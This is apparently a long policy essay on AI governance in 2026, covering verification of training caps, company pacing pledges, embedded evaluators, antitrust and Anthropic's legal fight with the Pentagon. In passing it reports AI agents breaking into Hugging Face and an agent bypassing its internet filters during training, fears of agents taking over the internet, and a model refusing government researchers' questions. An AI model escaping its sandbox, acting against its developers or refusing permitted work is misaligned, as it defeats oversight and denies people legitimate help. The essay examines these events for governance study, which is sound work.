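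Satellites can observe a country's data centres without its permission. They mainly reveal cooling equipment, from which analysts estimate a site's power use, but the estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, TechSpot reports. Epoch AI estimated that on 3 December 2026 its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Most of the database's sites are in the United States, where permits and company documents are easy to find. Electricity records are of limited use because cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw steady power day and night. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

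### Seeing what the chips do without seeing the secrets

Inspectors need records from inside a known data centre to learn what it is doing. Those records could expose an AI company's most valuable assets, so a government might accept a cap on training but refuse inspections that could let a rival copy a model.

Engineers could build the recording into the chip, which would give the most complete record. Ansari estimates that this would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today could by then be reproduced in a month on about 15 to 240 chips. Such meters would still be useful on declared chips, since they check each chip separately, but they would arrive too late to help much with small hidden clusters.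 Replacing old chips would also be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four million H100s, which would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Separate devices beside the chips may be more practical, because technicians can add them to existing data centres. A network device can record samples of the data that chips exchange, and a sensor can measure their power use. Inspectors compare these readings with what the developer says it ran. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of the power, they ask about the rest. This method has a margin of error, so a small undeclared job could go unnoticed.

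*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to protect developers' secrets during checks. For each piece of work, the data centre issues a cryptographic commitment, a short code that commits it to specific data without revealing that data. The developer later sends the data itself to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and guard. Computers there confirm that the data matches the code, test whether the work broke any rule, and release only the result, so neither government sees the other's model.

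The experts disagree about how soon this could work. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install devices beside the chips in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress. The estimate of several months seems too hopeful, since Harack and colleagues also say the cost and time of installing network devices at scale are unknown. Overall, they conclude more cautiously that governments cannot verify rules on data centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, most of the specific technical problems were getting little or no attention.

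Relying on informants takes much less preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a large secret project would have to trust many people. Intelligence agencies can also look for hidden sites, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But a state can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. The team could also shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, so informants would become less useful as the technology became more dangerous.

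### What a training cap would miss

A cap on the computing power used in a model's original training run would not count two later ways of improving the model. Developers can train the finished model a little more on selected examples, which usually takes less than 1% of the original computing power. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP, this is under 10²⁴, or less than a month on 1,000 chips. They can also let a model compute for longer before it answers, which requires no further training. Inspectors could set separate limits for such work on monitored chips, but they would have to tell it apart from ordinary use. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, Ansari reports, but researchers have not systematically tested it on operators who are trying to avoid detection. Even at 95% accuracy, it would misjudge about 50 jobs in every 1,000.

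**Distributed runs.** Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the weights described above) on computers on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. Frontier models are far larger, and it is unclear whether the method can work at their scale. If it can, finding large data centres will matter less. Informants would still be useful, and so would a chip register, because it covers chips wherever they are. Harack and colleagues think verification is possible even if distributed training loses almost no efficiency, but only if it covers small data centres too. Cloud companies would also have to share records, since each might see only an innocent-looking part of a run.

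Verification can do little about a model whose weights are already public. Shavit warned that such a model can run on consumer hardware, so governments could stop its use only by monitoring personal computers, which he considered ethically unacceptable. An agreement would therefore not control models that have already been published or anything people build from them.

Armed forces have the best means of hiding a data centre and the strongest reasons to refuse inspectors. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspections expose less of it. They also suggest research into data centres housed in containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to an undisclosed place. Rules on how AI behaves inside weapons would be even harder to check, and they expect only limited verification of those rules even after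 five years of work.

Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is actively hiding its work, though they consider the top of that range difficult to conceal. Washington could therefore be fairly confident that Beijing had no hidden cluster able to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, but could not rule out a smaller one that would take 290 days. That may be enough for some governments. In the racing game above, a government that put the chance of disaster at 40% needed only 60% confidence in its rival's restraint. A government that expected a single hidden project to decide the outcome would need much more confidence.

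## How far can companies coordinate without a treaty?

The companies that train frontier models hold most of the records an inspector would want, and they can slow down without waiting for governments to agree. In 2026 several of them promised to let outsiders check their work and two delayed training, but these steps were voluntary and the companies can reverse them.

### The letter and the plan

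In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's researchers wrote that AI could not yet do this but might be able to sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They thought a meaningful slowdown would have to involve several well-resourced developers in more than one country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

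On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading American AI developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. This is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown.

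Amodei signed the letter himself. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. Altman said OpenAI had helped word it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the letter was hardly a staff revolt. Its signatories and their employers faced the same problem, that no developer felt able to leave the race on its own.

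On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace now. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A swarm that was no better aligned but more capable might, he feared, take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
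2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed with the plan the same day and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), but is not reported to have made a matching pledge. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*).

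Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would have done little about the summer's breaches, because most of the agents involved ran on unreleased models.

### What slowed down

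After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had already stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got past the filters on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved operating other software. Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

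Anthropic's delay became public on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Smaller research projects continue.

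Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make the next one more capable, though they may use it for safety work. This gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to his plan. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. In the racing model of Armstrong and his colleagues, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, so a company acting alone can't delay for long without losing that lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October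 and 18 November.

Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown at Anthropic, though. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and listed its shares on the Nasdaq the same month, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on CNBC. Outsiders also have to rely on the company's own account of when it would otherwise have started training, which an evaluator working inside the company could check against internal plans.

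Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), had proposed a tougher test in June. He argued that if the company with the best model really wants to slow self-improvement, it should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. A rival could use the model to build a better one, so Howard was wrong to claim that the frontier would then stand still by definition. But the leading company could stop using its model for this research without anyone's permission, and Anthropic's 14-day rule is a very short version of that step.

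### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor what its models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
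- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
- make an independent committee of its board responsible for overseeing all this and getting problems fixed.

The first commitment directly addresses the summer's breaches, but the signatories did not agree to train more slowly or to hold back any model. Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for a general slowdown, called the accord "a significant positive step". Amodei also signed, although he had asked for a slower pace 17 days earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

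Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirement, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It provides for no government auditor or common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose who examines it and how. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

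The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an inquiry into the AI developers, comes closest to being an enforcer. It can act against a company that deceives its customers, so a developer that falsely claimed to have an auditor would be taking a risk. A developer that openly dropped its promise would probably be safe.

### Evaluators at work

Outside evaluators are now working inside two of the companies. The first one Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that it pays for the work and that already ran a joint business group with it. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

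METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, is a more independent choice. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms.

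| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, data, records and researchers, depending on the assessment |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it | Two reports, including what Apollo could not assess |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
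| What staff say | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Zvi thinks the four groups are good choices but that OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

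The rule on what staff say looks worse after OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, gives both accounts. Whichever is right, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may tell an evaluator less.

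The numbers are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adding that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people can still find a lot if they can choose where to look, and METR's terms seem to allow that better than Apollo's. No reports of similar teams at Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI had appeared by early December.

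### Competition law

If rivals agreed to slow down together, none would lose ground to the others, but the agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a joint slowdown can look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A statute on joint research gives only partial protection.

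Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. Loupia points to a European precedent from 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers who agreed to hold back would also be keeping a better product from their customers, though they could say that they were agreeing to more safety and the carmakers to less.

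By 21 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) already faced an antitrust suit over the alleged slowdown, which claimed that it could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). (Other plaintiffs have sued the developers to stop them building AI at all.)

Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). AI companies then approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the head of antitrust at the Justice Department, offered a meeting to any developer with a specific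 concern. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held Woodward's post, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

Kanter is probably right about test methods and warnings. Since 2014 the two agencies have told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this guidance does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which is what pacing involves.

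A law would avoid the difficulty, since companies that each obey the same rule have not made an agreement. American companies may also lobby for such a law together. Amodei (2026) therefore turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period, along with power for the authorities to stop a company from training or deploying a model that lacks adequate safeguards. Such a bill may have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though Trump could veto it.

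### Do the leading firms want to protect their position?

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump informally, has accused Anthropic's leaders of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning they want rules their competitors cannot meet. He said this agenda could lead to an effort to ban open-source models, according to To Vima. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) supports safety talks but calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that developers with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out.

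The companies' defenders have some good replies. Amodei's proposals apply only to developers at or near the frontier, and he has long wanted to spare smaller ones, as Lawfare notes. According to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, he also made the same case when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, testifying to the Senate in favour of regulation in July 2023.

An exemption for small companies would help start-ups less than it appears to, because they would lose it on reaching the frontier, just when they became serious competitors. But the motives behind these proposals are hard to establish, and a self-serving rule can still be right, so it is more useful to ask which companies each proposal would burden most. Audits and risk reports cost about the same whatever a company's revenue, so they burden newcomers most. A waiting period would hurt the leader most, because it has the best model to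 set aside. The antitrust exemption deserves the most suspicion, because it would let the largest competitors discuss their plans in private.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times has made a similar charge, describing Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve American "hegemony" in AI, Alberto reports. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* confirms that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while seeking its cooperation. Beijing therefore has a reason to distrust even a sincere pacing plan from an American company.

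### What companies could bring to an agreement

An international agreement would need information that only the developers have. They are usually the first to know when an agent escapes from a test, so the planned US-China incident channel would depend on their reports. They also keep the training records that an inspector would compare with readings from the chips.

Companies can also give outsiders access. METR's terms at Anthropic are a small trial of what treaty inspectors would need, since METR can study internal records and publish its conclusions without revealing a model's architecture. But METR is an American organisation that Anthropic invited in, and both the company and the American government would resist an inspector from Beijing more. The accord's signatories have also agreed to meet regularly on standards. If they agree on common ways to test a model or seal off a test environment,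 diplomats could copy these into a treaty.

Companies cannot make commitments on behalf of states, however. The executives who appealed to the Security Council in September could not change American policy, and Trump rejected the slowdown they wanted. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examined whether developers could lawfully agree to a verified pause. Even if they could, they would have no right to inspect a Chinese competitor or a government's secret project, and no way to penalize either. American developers cannot always set limits for their own government, as their disputes over military contracts show.

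## Who decides how armed forces may use a company's AI?

Armed forces increasingly rely on AI models that private companies build mainly for civilian customers. A company that sells a missile doesn't control how it is used, but an AI developer usually licenses its model under terms that can forbid lawful uses. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop such terms. The company refused, and the two have been in court since March.

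### What the Pentagon asked and what Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in November 2024 through the software company Palantir, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, followed in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, and the two sides agree on most of it. Anthropic's terms for defence work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

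Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits, and it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The limits caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written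 to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The demand was part of a general policy. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. According to the strategy behind the order, quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*, moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Yet the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who decides how the military may use Claude, rather than about any planned operation.

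Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company never wanted a role in approving operations. It had offered a clause disclaiming "any right to control or veto" the department's lawful operational decisions, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic may have meant its offer to consider exceptions as flexibility, but a commander would take it as a requirement to ask permission in the middle of a battle.

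The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another defence supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Press reports in the court file identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). It is not clear what the executive asked. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that his company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

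### From ultimatum to blacklist

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of its contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

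On 26 February Amodei said publicly that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

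Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation* explains that each relied on a different law. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo written on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. To change a model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government later abandoned Michael's claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

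The government kept a narrower argument, that Anthropic might build unwanted behaviour into a model before delivery. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told the court AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like a piece of hardware. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other models in this respect. A signed promise to allow all lawful uses would not remove hidden behaviour either.

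### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026). The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

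| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
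| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | A serious fault | A harmless error |
| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Exclusion from defence work stands |

Lin found that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers but had gone far beyond this to make an example of a critic. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, which supports her finding. The company had also imposed the same two restrictions for two years without anyone calling it a threat.

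The majority in Washington drew the opposite conclusion from the timing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had given Anthropic contracts even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. He wrote that the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion.

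Each explanation seems to account for part of what happened. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but not why Hegseth told military suppliers to stop using Claude even for unrelated work, such as an army boot maker's accounts. The California case covered that wider ban, while the Washington case dealt only with exclusion from defence contracts, which is easier to justify as an ordinary choice of supplier.

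The Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to disrupt its function. Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage. The majority accepted that the company's intentions were noble, but said that training Claude to refuse some tasks is deliberate manipulation whatever the motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law requires malice.

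The majority's reading is too broad. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could declare any of them a supply chain risk whenever it chose. The two restrictions in dispute were only contract terms, and the evidence of actual refusals was thin. Steptoe mentions researchers at one agency whose questions Claude would not answer. Lin says the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. But the judges gave the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt on national security and asked only whether its fear was reasonable.

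On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse expects it to grant the rehearing, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

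For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for the department, but the rest of the government can use Claude. Michael said in June that the department's move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reports. The deadline for finishing was 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. But in April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

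### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI's general policy banned military use of its models until January 2024. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published allow the models to be used for all lawful purposes, but bar them from directing autonomous weapons on their own where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism from users and staff, the company added a few days later that nobody may intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

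OpenAI's limits sound like Anthropic's but depend more on rules that the government can change. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not ban such weapons outright. If the Pentagon relaxed the policy, OpenAI's limit would relax too. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", and later apologised for the memo's tone.

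The criticism was partly unfair. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud with its own safety systems, and says that its cleared engineers stay involved. That gives it some ability to notice and block a forbidden use, which Anthropic lacked. (It also gives OpenAI more power to "manipulate" its product than Anthropic ever had, in the sense that the D.C. Circuit adopted.)

Google's position has changed the most. In 2017 the company began helping the Pentagon's Project Maven identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The protest changed Google's conduct for some years, but the project continued because other companies took over the work.

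In February 2025 Google dropped those pledges, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That December, its Gemini model became the first on GenAI.mil. Press reports in April 2026 said Google had also agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

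| Company | What the Pentagon may do | Stated limits | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its exclusion | Most intelligence, cyber and military work | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, but only by going to court or ending the contract |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of weapons where rules require human control | OpenAI in part, through its own safety systems |
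| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | A statement of what the model is not intended for | Largely the government |

In March, a group of employees at Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed in support, which suggests that opinion within the military establishment is not uniform either.

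### Should elected governments have the last word?

The public cannot vote out the head of an AI company as it can a president, whom Congress can also check by changing the law or withholding money. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of something essential should not keep control over lawful military uses.

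Anthropic could accept much of this argument, since it offered to leave. The argument justifies buying from another company, but not punishing one for declining. Thayer concedes that a company may decline, which makes the wider ban harder to defend.

The word "lawful" also poses a difficulty, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful in classified operations, and courts seldom see those decisions. For example, American agencies can buy some location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a file on almost everybody. Each purchase might be legal even though Congress never decided to allow the combined files. In such cases, leaving the decision to "elected governments" means leaving it to officials, because elected lawmakers have not made it.

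Supporters of the Pentagon can rightly answer that Congress should fill such gaps, and that a company's terms are a poor substitute because the company can rewrite them. Anthropic itself gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. These are reasons for Congress to act, but until it does, the contract may contain the only limits.

The best reason for the Pentagon not to sign, even if it plans neither of the disputed uses, is that definitions matter in combat. A warship under attack by a swarm of drones may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot. Its commander needs to know beforehand whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare, and should not have to ask a supplier. Better drafting could probably have solved this, for instance by exempting defence against incoming missiles and drones.

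### May a developer refuse?

A developer can refuse a military use because it thinks its product is unsafe for the task or because it thinks the task is wrong. Anthropic refused for both reasons, and the two deserve different treatment.

On safety, the maker often knows best where its product fails. Aircraft manufacturers specify maximum loads, and air forces don't consider those limits a veto. Amodei described his two limits similarly, saying they came from how Claude behaves and not from second-guessing the Pentagon. Such a limit should be lifted if trials show that the product is reliable enough. The Pentagon can reply that it runs its own tests and will accept the risk of failure. But it also told a court that it cannot evaluate these models the way it evaluates hardware, which makes the supplier's warning more valuable.

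A developer has no special expertise on whether a use is legitimate, only the freedom of any seller to decline a sale. How much power this gives it depends on the market. When several companies offer similar models, one refusal delays the military and costs it money. If a single company had the only adequate model, it would settle national policy by refusing, and the government's objection would be much stronger. Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers.

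Commanders have good reason to prefer limits written into a contract over limits built into a model. In an emergency, an army can break a contract term and answer for it later, but it has no such option if the model refuses an order. The D.C. Circuit's ruling works against written limits, because it lets the Pentagon treat a supplier's restrictions as a supply chain risk even when the supplier has no access to the model in use. A company that expects punishment for stating its limits openly may say less about them, which would leave the military knowing less about what it has bought.

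A law could meet the main objections on both sides. If Congress decided which military uses of AI to forbid, elected officials would set the limits, which would apply to every supplier and would not depend on who runs Anthropic.

### How a state can compel a company

The mildest pressure is the power to buy. By requiring the same clause in every contract, the Pentagon made its terms the price of entry to a large market. The American government also has stronger means:

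- **Exclusion.** The supply chain laws let it bar a company from its own contracts and from its contractors' defence work. After the September ruling it may be able to do this to any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.
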